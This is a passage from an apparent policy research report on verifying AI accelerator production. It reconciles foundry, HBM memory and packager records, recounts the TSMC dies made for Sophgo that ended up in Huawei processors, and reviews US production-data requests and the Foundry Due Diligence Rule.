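| Memory maker to packager | Stacks shipped, with serial numbers and test results | Stacks received, placed and left over |
| Packager to designer | Packages shipped, with their marks | Packages received and sold |

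The memory maker's record has probably improved. Memory makers used to send stacks to TSMC and other foundries for packaging without fully testing them, according to a report cited by TrendForce, and one bad stack could ruin a whole package. Nvidia then told them to test every stack before sending it. SK hynix now uses a Genesem sorting machine to put individual stacks on trays, and E142 has maps for trays.

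No company automatically has the complete history. Huntley explains how a designer would investigate a failed module. The designer sends the module's identity to the packager, which replies with a report on the assembly and the identities of the dies inside. The designer then asks each foundry about the dies it made. The foundries report directly to the designer because the packager may not know what the dies do, and the designer may not want it to know.

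The designer is therefore the easiest source of a complete record, but a verifier who used only the designer's copy would lose much of the benefit of having records from three companies. If Nvidia passed on TSMC's and SK hynix's reports, it could change both so that they still matched. To guard against this, the verifier would have to collect the records from each company separately.

The industry has not built its traceability standards to show how many chips were made. Under the SEMI draft that Huntley describes, a device's identity should not reveal the lot number or how many devices the supplier shipped, because that could help competitors or hackers. Anyone who wants more information needs a business relationship with a confidentiality agreement. SEMI also began work on a standard for the chain of custody between companies, but Huntley says SEMI decided to build consensus among companies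 and other standards bodies first.

Even inside one company, the data may be hard to find. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Ensuring Reliability Becomes Harder In Multi-Die Assemblies*, Aftkhar Aslam of yieldWerx asks whether the history of a customer's lots is in the manufacturing execution system (MES), the accounting system or Excel files. A spreadsheet is much easier to alter than thousands of machine entries, so a verifier should trust it less.

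Old records may survive in one database after the company has deleted them from another. Dimitry Wishaupt of Siemens says manufacturers regularly purge the production database to keep it fast, but can keep the data in a separate reporting database for as long as they like. Boyd Finlay of Tignis, an analytics company, told Semiconductor Engineering that manufacturers need seven years of process and machine history to understand rare failures. If packagers kept records that long, they would have them for nearly all the accelerators now in use, but Finlay's advice doesn't show that they do.

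### Balancing dies, stacks and packages

The packager in the invented example tests its 504 accelerators. Fourteen fail and 490 ship. Of the 1,008 dies, 980 are in the packages that shipped and 28 are in those that failed.

For the memory, the equation is:

stacks delivered = stacks in shipped packages + stacks in failed packages + stacks in stock

The memory maker delivered 4,100 stacks. At eight stacks per package, the 490 shipped packages contain 3,920 and the 14 failed packages contain 112, for a total of 4,032. The packager should have 68 left, assuming it started with none and broke none in the process.

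Now suppose the packager makes another 50 accelerators and leaves them out of its records. It needs 100 more dies and 400 more stacks. The foundry could supply 42 of the dies by pretending to scrap wafer 12 and the other 58 by reporting good dies as failures. In that case the foundry's records would agree with the packager's. The memory maker's would not:

| | Honest records | 50 hidden packages |
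|---|---|---|
| Dies really used | 1,008 | 1,108 |
| Packages really made | 504 | 554 |
| Stacks delivered, according to the memory maker | 4,100 | 4,500 |
| Stacks used, according to the packager | 4,032 | 4,032 |
| Stacks that should be in stock | 68 | 468 |
| Stacks that inspectors find in stock | 68 | 68 |
| Missing stacks | 0 | 400 |

To close the gap, the memory maker would also have to keep 400 stacks out of its records. With eight memory dies and one base die per stack, that means hiding 3,600 dies. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* notes that some stacks have 12 memory dies, which would raise the total to 5,200. The memory maker would also need its own false scrap entries and test results.

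The memory maker might instead record the 400 stacks as sold to another customer. A verifier who checked only one packager would miss this, so the account has to include every buyer of HBM. Epoch AI does something similar from the outside, tracking processor wafers, HBM and packaging capacity separately for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. However, its figures are estimates and are too imprecise to reveal a discrepancy of a few hundred stacks.

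Some cheating would escape the memory count. The packager could use its 68 spare stacks to make eight hidden accelerators, with four stacks left over. The records would still balance, and only someone who counted the stacks in the storeroom would notice. Eight accelerators are not many, but real stocks can be much larger. If China had bought 13 million foreign stacks, as SemiAnalysis estimated, and inspectors miscounted the remaining stock by 1% of that number, the error would be 130,000 stacks, enough for 16,250 accelerators.

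A more dangerous trick is to misreport the results of the final test. If the packager declared 50 working accelerators to be failures, it would report 64 failures and 440 shipments. Every die and stack would be in the records, and all three companies' figures would agree. The failure rate would rise from 2.8% to 12.7%, which might look suspicious but is plausible for a new product. Inspectors would need to see the failed packages, read their marks and watch someone destroy them.

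Inspectors also need the correct number of stacks per package for each product. Nvidia's H100 has room for six stacks, but in the common SXM version only five are working memory and the sixth is a dummy piece of silicon, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Capacity Constraints*. If inspectors assumed six, they would calculate that 504 packages used 3,024 stacks instead of 2,520. The packager could divert the other 504 stacks and make 100 more H100s without creating a discrepancy in the stack count.

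### How independent the three sets of books are

The memory count is useful only if the memory maker would not join in the deception. In the invented example, the foundry, the memory maker and the packager are separate companies. In reality, TSMC makes Nvidia's processor dies and joins them to the memory, so it holds both the die record and the package record. Agreement between those two records would prove little. But TSMC could not produce the memory dies, so a hidden run of Nvidia accelerators would still need help from SK hynix or another memory maker.

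TSMC is taking on more base die production. TrendForce reports that SK hynix has outsourced its base dies to TSMC since HBM4, the latest generation. Hsu (2025) expected Micron to make its own base dies for HBM4 and use TSMC for standard HBM4E, while Samsung would keep making its own standard base dies. Outsourcing can help a verifier who suspects the memory maker, because 400 unrecorded stacks need 400 base dies, and TSMC would have a record of them. The base dies provide no extra check if the suspect is TSMC.

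Samsung has both a foundry and a memory business, so if it also packaged an accelerator, the die, memory and packaging records could all belong to one company. A verifier could still look for contradictions between departments, but Samsung's management could order all of them to leave out the same 50 packages.

A shared customer is less of a problem than a shared owner. Nvidia has considerable influence over its suppliers, and according to a report cited by TrendForce, SK hynix aligns its HBM supply with Nvidia's orders. Counterpoint Research's *The Trillion Dollar Bottleneck* (2026) describes a new arrangement, NVHBM, in which Nvidia designs the whole base-die layer and the memory maker builds it to order. Nvidia would know more about the stacks, but the memory maker would still have its own production logs and invoices, and would have to falsify them to support a false count. A custom stack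 may be easier to account for than a standard one, because it fits fewer products.

State control is a more serious problem, because a government can order the foundry, the memory maker and the packager to leave out the same chips if all three are in its country. More people would have to keep the secret, but the records would agree. Imported parts make this harder because the foreign seller keeps its own sales records. While Huawei was using memory from South Korea, a verifier could in principle have asked the Korean companies how much they had sold. A verifier loses this check if the country makes its own HBM.

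Records from companies in two countries may not satisfy everyone either. TSMC is in Taiwan and SK hynix is in South Korea, and both places depend on the United States for their security. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that the US government would persuade both companies to keep a secret, so records that match would reassure them less than they would reassure a neutral observer.

The memory check does not work for accelerators without HBM, and one new model of this kind accounts for about half of Huawei's estimated output in 2026. HBM is useful to a verifier because it has few buyers. Phones and PCs use so many ordinary memory chips that nobody would notice the few thousand needed for 50 hidden accelerators. Without the memory check, the verifier would have only the foundry's and the packager's records, which would not be independent if one company did both jobs. Package substrates,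 the boards on which packagers mount the dies, might partly replace the memory check. Each package needs one, so if a separate company supplied them, the verifier could compare its deliveries with the number of packages.

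## TSMC dies made for Sophgo that ended up in Huawei processors

The tricks described so far all involve leaving chips out of a record or falsely reporting them as failures. Huawei apparently obtained TSMC dies without either. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made millions of dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and they ended up in Huawei's Ascend accelerators. TSMC was wrong about what the dies were and who would use them, but no public account suggests that it failed to record them.

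### Orders, discovery and investigation

TSMC used to make chips for Huawei. In 2020 the US government barred TSMC from doing so without a licence, a rule it could impose because TSMC's factories use American technology. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. By then Huawei had stockpiled TSMC chips, and it was still putting them into new laptops in late 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024).

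The House Select Committee on China (2026) calls Sophgo a front company through which Huawei obtained dies in 2023 and 2024. According to the committee, Sophgo ordered the wafers as if for its own products. The dates may be incomplete, because a think tank cited by Bloomberg says the chip in question, the Ascend 910B, was in servers as early as 2022. Either the first 910Bs contained dies from somewhere else, or the orders began earlier. TSMC's records of lot starts should show which is true.

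In October 2024, Bloomberg reported that TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, had found a TSMC die in Huawei's 910B. The same month, TSMC told the US and Taiwanese authorities that a customer's chip might have reached a restricted company, and it stopped shipping to Sophgo. Two people familiar with the matter later told Reuters that the chip TSMC had made for Sophgo matched the one in the 910B (Freifeld, 2025, *TSMC could face US$1 billion or more fine from US probe*).

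Sophgo denied any connection with Huawei in a statement on its website, according to TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024). Huawei told Bloomberg that it had not produced any chips via TSMC since the 2020 restrictions took effect, and that it "has never launched the 910B chip". Both of Huawei's claims could be literally true, because Sophgo may have placed the orders and Huawei had never held a launch event for the 910B. Baidu had nevertheless ordered more than 1,000 of the chips.

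In November 2024 the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips of 7 nanometres or below to China. In January 2025 it put Sophgo on the same restricted list as Huawei and adopted a rule on how foundries must check their customers. Freifeld reported in April that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the investigation. The maximum fine is twice the value of the illegal transactions, so a fine of $1 billion would imply illegal transactions worth at least $500 million.

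No settlement appears to have become public by early December 2026. Later evidence contradicts Notebookcheck's report that TSMC had already paid a $1 billion fine for the leak. In February 2026 the chip equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for illegal exports, and Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) ranks that as the second-highest penalty in the export control agency's history. The highest was the $300 million that the hard disk maker Seagate paid in 2023, so TSMC can't have been fined $1 billion by then. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC says it is still cooperating with the authorities and names a patent dispute as its only material legal proceeding. The House committee still called the penalty "potential" in August 2026.

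Without a settlement, the public also has no official figure for the diversion. According to Freifeld, the Commerce Department typically starts such a case with a letter giving the dates and value of the alleged violations. TSMC is not publicly known to have received one.

### Estimates of a number that TSMC should know

Government officials told the Washington think tank CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei now had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Another CSIS report, *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, gives the number as 2 million. Patel and colleagues estimated more than 2.9 million. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly three million chips that matched Sophgo's design and probably went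 to Huawei. Freifeld's Reuters article does not explain how Heim reached this number.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* says Huawei bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers through Sophgo. The House committee's letter repeats this amount, but its footnotes cite SemiAnalysis, so it is not a second source. The $500 million figure may also not be independent of the reported $1 billion fine, since it is exactly half that amount and SemiAnalysis mentions the two together.

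The value of the wafers isn't enough to determine the number of dies. If a wafer cost $10,000 and had room for 80 dies, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers. Two million good dies would then mean 40 per wafer, a yield of 50%, and 2.9 million would mean 58 per wafer, a yield of about 73%. At $8,000 a wafer, the same money would buy 62,500 wafers, and the yields would be 40% and 58%. All four yields are believable.

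TSMC's invoices should give the price, and its manufacturing execution system should list every wafer it finished for Sophgo. If TSMC also tested the wafers, it has the number of good dies too. The company has been giving documents to the US authorities, so the Commerce Department may already have the exact total. The officials who spoke to CSIS may have taken their figure from that total, but "more than 2 million" is too vague to tell.

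An Ascend 910C holds two dies, so the gap between 2 million and 2.9 million dies is enough for 450,000 accelerators. That is more than two-thirds of the 653,000 910Cs that Patel and colleagues forecast for all of 2025.

### Why the foundry's records did not expose the buyer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce Department's export control agency, gave the fullest official explanation in a rule it adopted after the diversion. The rule's account of the problem does not name Sophgo, but it describes several ways a foundry can unknowingly make a restricted chip.

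The simplest deception is for the customer to lie about what the chip can do. US controls depend on a chip's performance, which a foundry does not need to know to make it. Since 2023, the agency had advised foundries to be suspicious of products with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limit. The guidance did not help foundries check customers' claims about those chips.

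The foundry may also never see the finished product. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a customer who orders a die with slightly fewer transistors than the guideline, then hires another company to package it into a product that exceeds the limit. Packaging can also change the number of dies in a processor. The Ascend 910C, for example, has twice as many processor dies as the 910B. According to the House committee, Huawei obtained its supply because foundries were exporting unpackaged dies. A packager would have seen HBM go into the same package, but TSMC would have had only a record of wafers shipped.

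Even a foundry that does its own packaging may not be allowed to investigate. The agency says contracts can prohibit foundries from analysing confidential information such as a design file, presumably because the same foundry makes chips for the designer's competitors. A foundry that does analyse the file may still struggle to work out the chip's performance.

Finally, TSMC's customers often sell to companies that TSMC doesn't deal with, so a shipment from a designer to another company is normal. Qualcomm and MediaTek, for instance, order mobile chips that end up in Xiaomi's phones (Taipei Times, 2025).

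TSMC gives much the same explanation in its annual report, saying that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses its customers' products. The 2025 edition adds that foundries may be unable to check a chip's performance independently, a sentence that was not in the report for 2024. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, whose first author was a lawyer at TSMC, also says foundries relied on customers' statements and found it hard to detect false ones. TSMC has an interest in saying this because it may face a large fine. The Bureau of Industry and Security is investigating TSMC and has less reason to excuse it, so the Bureau's agreement is stronger evidence.

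But the agency's account doesn't rule out that TSMC had reason to ask questions. Heim argued that TSMC should not have made the design for any company headquartered in China, because it was for AI and might reach Huawei. TSMC had also made the original Ascend 910, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reports that Sophgo's chip closely resembled it. TSMC might have noticed the resemblance if it had compared new orders with a banned customer's old designs. However, it would have needed permission to use the files this way, and the chips were not identical. Photographs of the two dies showed that the 910B had fewer cores.

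### A correct count of wrongly described chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that controls should rely on facts that companies can verify. The foundry knows at once which process generation it used, and it can check the transistor count with the packager. Applied to the Sophgo case, the same test divides a foundry's record into entries the foundry can vouch for and entries it has to take from someone else:

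| Entry | Where the foundry gets it | Likely state of TSMC's record |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers started and finished | Its own machines | Correct |
| Process generation | Its own production | Correct |
| Good dies | Wafer test, if the foundry does it | Correct |
| Company that placed the order | Contract and invoices | Correct: Sophgo |
| Performance and purpose | The customer's statements | False or missing |
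| Final user | The customer's statements | False or missing |

The last two rows are inferred, because what Sophgo told TSMC about this chip does not appear to be public. If they are right, TSMC's record included every die, so it was complete, and it was probably authentic, but some of its entries were inaccurate. Comparing lot starts, machine logs and wafer maps would not reveal the problem, because they would all agree.

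A customer's false declaration could seriously distort the production figure in a chip balance. Suppose a treaty requires a foundry to report all the AI dies it makes. In one year it makes 10 million that customers declare as AI dies and another 2 million that a front company declares as something else. The foundry honestly reports 10 million AI dies, which is nearly 17% below the true number of 12 million, even though its records of total output are correct.

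A treaty could avoid this by counting every large die made with an advanced process, whatever the customer said it was for. Customers who claimed that their dies were not for AI would then have to show what happened to them. However, designers could evade the rule by splitting a processor into several smaller dies. A lower size limit could address this, but it would also cover many phone and PC processors, and inspectors would have much more to check.

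Inspectors could also detect false descriptions by counting Huawei's accelerators and comparing the number of dies inside them with the number China produced itself plus the number it declared as AI die imports. With 2.9 million undeclared dies, there could be up to 1.45 million more 910Cs than the records account for. The check would cover only the accelerators that Huawei let inspectors see.

A company that orders through a front also has little need to falsify factory records. Former State Department official Chris McGuire warned that Chinese companies could still use fronts to order custom chips from foundries, according to the Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026). Since November 2026, US rules have barred foundries from relying on customers' specifications to judge a chip's performance (Morales, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*,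 2026). The change addresses lies about performance, but a foundry still has to find out who is behind an order.

### What a teardown can establish

The error in this case came to light through a teardown of the finished product, in which analysts remove the package, photograph the die and examine its structure under a microscope. TechInsights' study of the older Ascend 910 covered the process generation, metal wiring layers, memory cells and likely manufacturing cost, according to the summary in the company's *Featured Report Analysis*. Analysts can use such details to identify the design and often the factory that made the die.

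A die's layout alone is not enough to identify the factory that made it, because two foundries can make similar-looking dies. Before the TechInsights finding, an analyst known as Kurnalsalts had published photographs of the 910B die, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* described the die as made by China's SMIC. The photographs correctly showed how the design differed from the original 910's, but it took a closer analysis to show that TSMC had made the die.

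The teardown also could not show on its own that anyone had broken the rules. Huawei had a legal stockpile of TSMC chips from before the ban, and Bloomberg noted that it was unclear whether Huawei had designed or ordered the 910B before it was blacklisted. The match with Sophgo's order made diversion much more likely. TSMC would not have found the buyer from its production totals alone, but once it had a die to compare, it could search its archive for the customer who had ordered that design. How TSMC made the comparison is not public.

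A teardown also provides little evidence of quantity or dates. TechInsights needed only one accelerator to find the TSMC die, and could have found it whether Huawei had ten such dies or three million. In August 2025, TechInsights announced that it had also analysed the newer 910C (TechInsights, 2025). TSMC replied that the die was the same one as in October 2024 and not "a more recently manufactured die" (quoted by Notebookcheck). It is easy to check from the design whether the dies match, but harder to check when they were made, because a foundry can make identical dies years apart.

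TSMC could have answered that question if the die had a plain ECID, like those in Nvidia's Tegra processors, by looking up when it started the lot and for whom. A lot from the summer of 2020 would have suggested the legal stockpile, and one from 2023 would have pointed to Sophgo. Examining the design can't distinguish these cases if Huawei ordered the same die before the ban.

It is not known whether the dies have readable ECIDs. TechInsights' public descriptions of its work on the Ascend chips don't mention any. Even if the dies have them, Huawei may have used a hashed format, and TSMC may not have the list. Analysts would also have to read the ID through the test port before taking the chip apart, because the port can't be used once the chip is destroyed. They might instead be able to read the blown fuses under a microscope, but they would need to know which digit each fuse represents.

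With readable ECIDs, inspectors could also look for other diversions by reading the lot numbers from a sample of Huawei accelerators and asking TSMC which customer each lot was made for. Suppose 1% of the TSMC dies had come through a second front company. A random sample of 300 dies, or 150 accelerators if they are 910Cs with two dies each, would have about a 95% chance of including at least one die from that company. TSMC could then add up the dies it had made for the company, so inspectors would know the size of the second diversion without finding the rest of the chips.

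## US demands for chipmakers' production data, 2021 to 2026

TSMC gave the Commerce Department documents about Sophgo because it was under investigation. Three years earlier, the department had asked the whole chip industry for production data without alleging wrongdoing. The companies answered but withheld much of the data needed for a chip balance. Since 2025, the department has also required foundries to report some of their sales every quarter.

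### The request of September 2021

The reason for the request was a shortage. Carmakers were stopping assembly lines for lack of cheap chips, and officials suspected that some buyers were hoarding. In a notice of 24 September 2021, the department gave chipmakers, distributors and chip buyers until 8 November to answer a list of questions. Several of the questions for chipmakers would also interest someone counting chips:

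| Question | Use in a chip balance |
|---|---|
| Annual sales for 2019 to 2021, by type of chip and process generation | Sales, but not output |
| Products with the largest backlog, and last month's sales of each | Recent sales of a few products |
| Three largest customers for each product, and their shares | Where the chips went |
| Usual and current inventory, in days | Stocks, once converted into units |
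| Time needed for each stage of production | Roughly when the factory started the chips |

Full answers would have allowed a reasonable estimate of production, because a company either sells the chips it makes or adds them to its inventory. For example, if a company sold 1.2 million of one chip in a year, about 3,300 a day, while its inventory rose from 10 days of sales to 30, it added about 66,000 chips to inventory and so must have made about 1,266,000. The department didn't ask for data that would let it check this kind of estimate, such as wafers started, yields or lot numbers.

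Answering was formally voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told companies that she would rather not compel them but would have no choice if they refused. Her department would have struggled to seize records held only in Taiwan or South Korea. However, TSMC and Samsung depended on American customers and wanted subsidies for new American factories, so they had good reasons to cooperate.

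TSMC and the South Korean government still objected. TSMC's general counsel, Sylvia Fang, said in October that the company would not give away sensitive information, especially about its customers. South Korea's trade minister, Yeo Han-koo, complained to the US trade representative that the request was very broad and covered trade secrets. Korean commentators worried that the figures might reach Intel, which had just announced that it would make chips for other companies, in competition with Samsung and TSMC.

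TSMC answered by the deadline and said its response contained no data on specific customers. Samsung and SK hynix also answered, after the Korean government had discussed the scope of the request with Washington. The Korean press reported that both companies left out customer details and described inventories by broad product group.

Raimondo did not carry out her threat. In January 2022 the department published findings from more than 150 responses. One was that the typical buyer's stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five. The findings helped explain the shortage, but nobody could use them to work out how many chips a particular company had made. The department also had no practical way to check the answers against factory records. Even an ally that promised confidentiality and threatened compulsion had to accept answers without customer names. A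 treaty inspectorate would probably face more resistance, because some of its members would be rivals.

### What a competitor could learn from the numbers

Yield is valuable to competitors because it determines what a working die costs. Each wafer in the invented lot had room for 60 dies, and at a yield of 70%, 42 worked. If the foundry spends $6,000 to process a wafer, each good die costs it $143. At a yield of 50%, only 30 dies would work, and each would cost $200. A rival foundry that knew the yield could estimate how far TSMC could cut its price before losing money. A customer paying $250 per good die would learn whether the foundry was earning $107 or only $50 on each, and would bargain accordingly.

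Inventories matter most for memory chips, whose prices change quickly. If buyers knew that SK hynix had two months of unsold chips, they could wait for it to lower its price. If they knew it had almost none, they might rush to sign long contracts, which would suit SK hynix but not the buyers who signed last.

Customer data is the most sensitive because much of it belongs to someone else. Suppose a foundry sells 500,000 units of a product in a month, and its three largest customers take 60%, 25% and 10%. Anyone with these four numbers can calculate that the customers bought 300,000, 125,000 and 50,000 units. Designers order dies months before they sell the finished product, so AMD could use Nvidia's orders to predict how many accelerators Nvidia expected to sell two or three quarters later. A foundry that let this happen would soon lose customers and would probably have broken its contracts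 with them.

Total production of an older chip is much less sensitive. Huang announced totals for Hopper and Blackwell, presumably because large numbers impress investors. A chip balance needs this kind of total, but a suspicious government would not take Huang's word for it, and the records that could support his totals include the yields, lots and orders that companies want to hide.

Delaying disclosure would reduce the harm. Nvidia's orders from two years ago are of little use to AMD, and a foundry's yield on a mature process is less interesting than its yield on a new one. Old figures would be good enough to establish an opening stock, but poor for detecting hidden production, because a country could have run the missing chips for two years before anyone noticed.

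### Laws that limit disclosure

Taiwan's Trade Secrets Act protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A company may disclose its own secrets, so the law would not stop TSMC from publishing its wafer output. But it restricts what TSMC may do with secrets its customers have entrusted to it. People who take trade secrets for use abroad without permission risk up to ten years in prison. In 2022 Taiwan added heavier penalties for stealing "national core key technologies", a category that now includes making chips at 14 nanometres and below.

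A wafer count is not manufacturing technology, but the complete log of a manufacturing execution system comes much closer, because it lists the steps in order and may include recipes and machine settings. Inspectors checking for false scrap entries would need part of this log, but not the recipes.

South Korea has a law for the same purpose, the Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology. A company that wants to export a "national core technology" needs government approval if it developed the technology with public money, and otherwise must notify the government. Advanced memory and foundry processes count as national core technologies, and Korean officials have interpreted the term broadly. In 2018, former Samsung workers and bereaved families sought workplace safety reports because they suspected that factory chemicals had caused illness. Experts at the industry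 ministry found that the reports contained national core technology, and an appeals commission delayed their release. Lot histories can surely qualify too if lists of chemicals and measuring points do.

American law mainly controls what officials do with data after they receive it. The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets without legal authority, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information. These laws should have given TSMC some reassurance in 2021 that its answers would not reach Intel. The same protections would be an obstacle under a treaty, because the Commerce Department could not simply pass TSMC's figures to foreign inspectors. Congress would probably have to permit it, or the companies would have to consent.

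### The Foundry Due Diligence Rule

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, known as BIS, stopped asking for a general picture of the industry and concentrated on chips that might end up in China. Its Foundry Due Diligence Rule, the response to diversions such as Sophgo's, reversed the burden of proof. When a foundry or packager wants to ship an advanced logic chip, it must presume that the chip is a controlled data-centre processor. "Advanced" means made with a 16/14-nanometre process or a newer one, or with transistors that are not flat. Under the original rule, the company then needed a licence to send the chip anywhere in the world, unless it could overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

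| Basis for overcoming the presumption | Company the government relies on |
|---|---|
| An approved or authorised company designed the chip | The designer |
| The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted places, and attests to a low transistor count | The foundry |
| An approved packager packages the chip and attests to a low transistor count | The packager |

The limit is 30 billion transistors for the whole package. For packages without HBM, it rises to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. Foundries and packagers don't have to count individual transistors, because the rule uses an approximation:

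approximate transistor count = transistors that fit on a square millimetre × area of the die

For a package with several dies, the company adds up their transistor counts. If a process fits 90 million transistors on a square millimetre, a die of 300 square millimetres counts as 27 billion, even if the designer left part of it empty. That is below the limit, but two such dies in one package count as 54 billion, which is above it. The rule therefore covers a customer who orders a modest die and has two of them packaged together elsewhere. A foundry that doesn't do the packaging can't attest to the count, so an approved packager must do so.

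A transistor count is good evidence of what kind of chip a company has made. It is almost useless for estimating how many were made, because one attestation can cover a design whether the packager assembles a hundred units or a million.

BIS initially named 33 approved designers and 24 approved packagers. The designers include Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Apple, Intel, Microsoft, Meta, Tesla and Cerebras. The packagers include Amkor and ASE, as well as the foundries TSMC, Samsung and Intel. An official committee considers each company's record on export controls, its history of buying advanced chips and its ability to prevent diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China can't join either list.

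An authorised designer has not been through this vetting, but it must have its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, have no Chinese parent, and agree to give the foundry information that the foundry passes on to BIS. BIS meant this status to be temporary. After a deadline, originally 13 April 2026, only designers that had applied for approval would be authorised, and only for 180 days after applying, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff explained to clients.

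TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told analysts on 16 January 2025, the day the rule took effect, that the impact looked manageable and that some affected customers outside AI were likely to get permission. The rule posed little threat to TSMC's business with its largest customers, since Apple, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm, Broadcom and MediaTek were all on the approved list.

### What foundries report every quarter

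The foundry sends the information on authorised designers to BIS under section 743.9 of the export regulations. In the March 2026 version of BIS's *Part 743*, each report must give the designer's name, address and contact person, the product names, the model numbers if the foundry knows them, and how many controlled chips the foundry sold to that designer in the quarter. The foundry must also attach a form stating whether the designer looks like a real business, whether anyone involved is on a US restricted list, and whether there are warning signs, such as a freight company as the final destination or a buyer who pays too much.

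These questions suit a search for front companies. A little-known designer that bought two million large dies in a year would stand out in the reports, and BIS could investigate while the foundry was still making them.

The reports leave out nearly all AI chips, so they are of little use for counting them. Foundries have to report only on authorised designers that are not also approved. TSMC therefore does not have to report its sales to Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI accelerators, or to AMD, Alphabet, Amazon or Broadcom. BIS required the reports to see what companies outside the approved list were buying, and it assumed that approved designers posed a low risk of diversion.

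Consider an invented foundry's output of AI processor dies in one quarter, starting with no stock:

| Dies | Number | In the report? |
|---|---|---|
| Sold to approved designers | 2,400,000 | No |
| Sold to authorised designers | 60,000 | Yes |
| Finished but not yet sold | 140,000 | No |
| Total made | 2,600,000 | 60,000 |

Even if accurate, the report would cover only 2.3% of production. That percentage falls further as authorised designers win approval. If the designer that bought the 60,000 dies became approved, the foundry would have nothing to report, although it would be making just as many chips.

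The number of integrated circuits sold, which foundries must report under Section 743.9, can also be ambiguous. A foundry that sells untested wafers may not know how many of their dies work, so two foundries might reasonably report different numbers for the same delivery. One reporting period runs from November to January, while TSMC's accounts follow the calendar quarter, so an analyst could not directly compare the reported sales with the company's revenue.

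The foundry also does not have to give lot numbers, wafer numbers or ECIDs, so BIS would not be able to tell from a report whether an accelerator found in China had come from a particular sale. It would have to ask the foundry. The omission is surprising because other sections of the same regulations require serial numbers for much simpler goods. Companies that export certain thermal cameras without individual licences have to list the serial number of each camera that has one, and exporters of high-performance computers to some countries must also give serial numbers.

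### Paperwork and confidentiality

BIS kept the burden low by placing the duty on the few foundries that can make such chips rather than on their many customers. It expected the whole rule to produce 375 extra licence applications a year. At its standard estimate of 29.4 minutes each, these would take about 184 hours, or less than five weeks of one person's work. That estimate can't include much time for legal advice. When BIS later extended the designers' deadline, it counted 385 hours for 20 more approved designers, or about 19 hours each, which is still little work for a company that can afford to design an advanced chip.

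The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) commented on the rule in March 2025. Its members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue and include nearly two-thirds of foreign chip companies (SIA, 2025). They therefore include both foundries that must file the reports and large designers that are exempt. Those designers would have the most to lose if BIS extended the reports to everyone, because a competitor could learn far more from Nvidia's quarterly volumes than from a start-up's.

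Commenters could also file a confidential version along with a public one. A company explaining how the reports might expose its volumes would naturally put the details in the confidential version, so the public comments may understate how strongly companies object.

### A year of changes

In April 2026 BIS moved the deadline for designers to apply for authorised status from 13 April to 31 December. BIS explained in *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) that companies needed more time to apply and officials needed more time to process the applications. The extension also prolonged the quarterly reports, because designers stay in them while they are authorised. A designer that applies on the last day could keep its status until 29 June 2027. After that, the reports will include only designers that applied recently, unless BIS changes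 the rule again.

A bigger problem was uncertainty about how much of the foundry rule still applied. It depended on a worldwide licence requirement from the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate regulation that the Biden administration had issued the same week. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but it left the text in the regulations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that it was unclear from then on which parts remained valid. On 6 August 2026 the chairman of the House Select Committee on China raised the foundry rule's uncertain status in a letter.

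BIS in effect replied with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. Most of the rule concerns Chinese companies that rent computing power in foreign data centres. It also formally repeals the worldwide licence requirement and replaces it with a narrower one, which covers China and other restricted countries and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule keeps the presumption about advanced chips but gives some designers fewer ways to overcome it.

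According to an article in a Korean trade newspaper, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a transistor count from the foundry or packager no longer removes the need for a licence if the designer or its ultimate parent is in a restricted country or one of the five added countries. Only the designer's own approved or authorised status still does. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from setting up fronts in Southeast Asia and splitting a design into dies that stay below the transistor limit. A Chinese designer can have neither status, so its foundry needs a licence even for a chip unrelated to AI. Morales wrote in November that TSMC had reportedly responded by pausing shipments to Chinese designers.

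The change also affects South Korea, where six of the 24 approved packagers are based. According to 이, small and medium-sized designers without approved status were the main users of the transistor-count exceptions. Samsung's foundry and the Korean packagers may lose some of these customers or have to wait for licences.

The November rule amends the part of the regulations that contains section 743.9, but neither its summary nor Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes mentions a change to the foundries' quarterly reports. The amendment may instead concern a new duty to report chips sent to American-owned companies in the five added countries. If so, the exemption for approved designers is still in place. The reports may even contain less information than before, because a designer whose chips never pass through a restricted country now has less reason to accept authorised status and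 the reporting that comes with it. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the details could still change.

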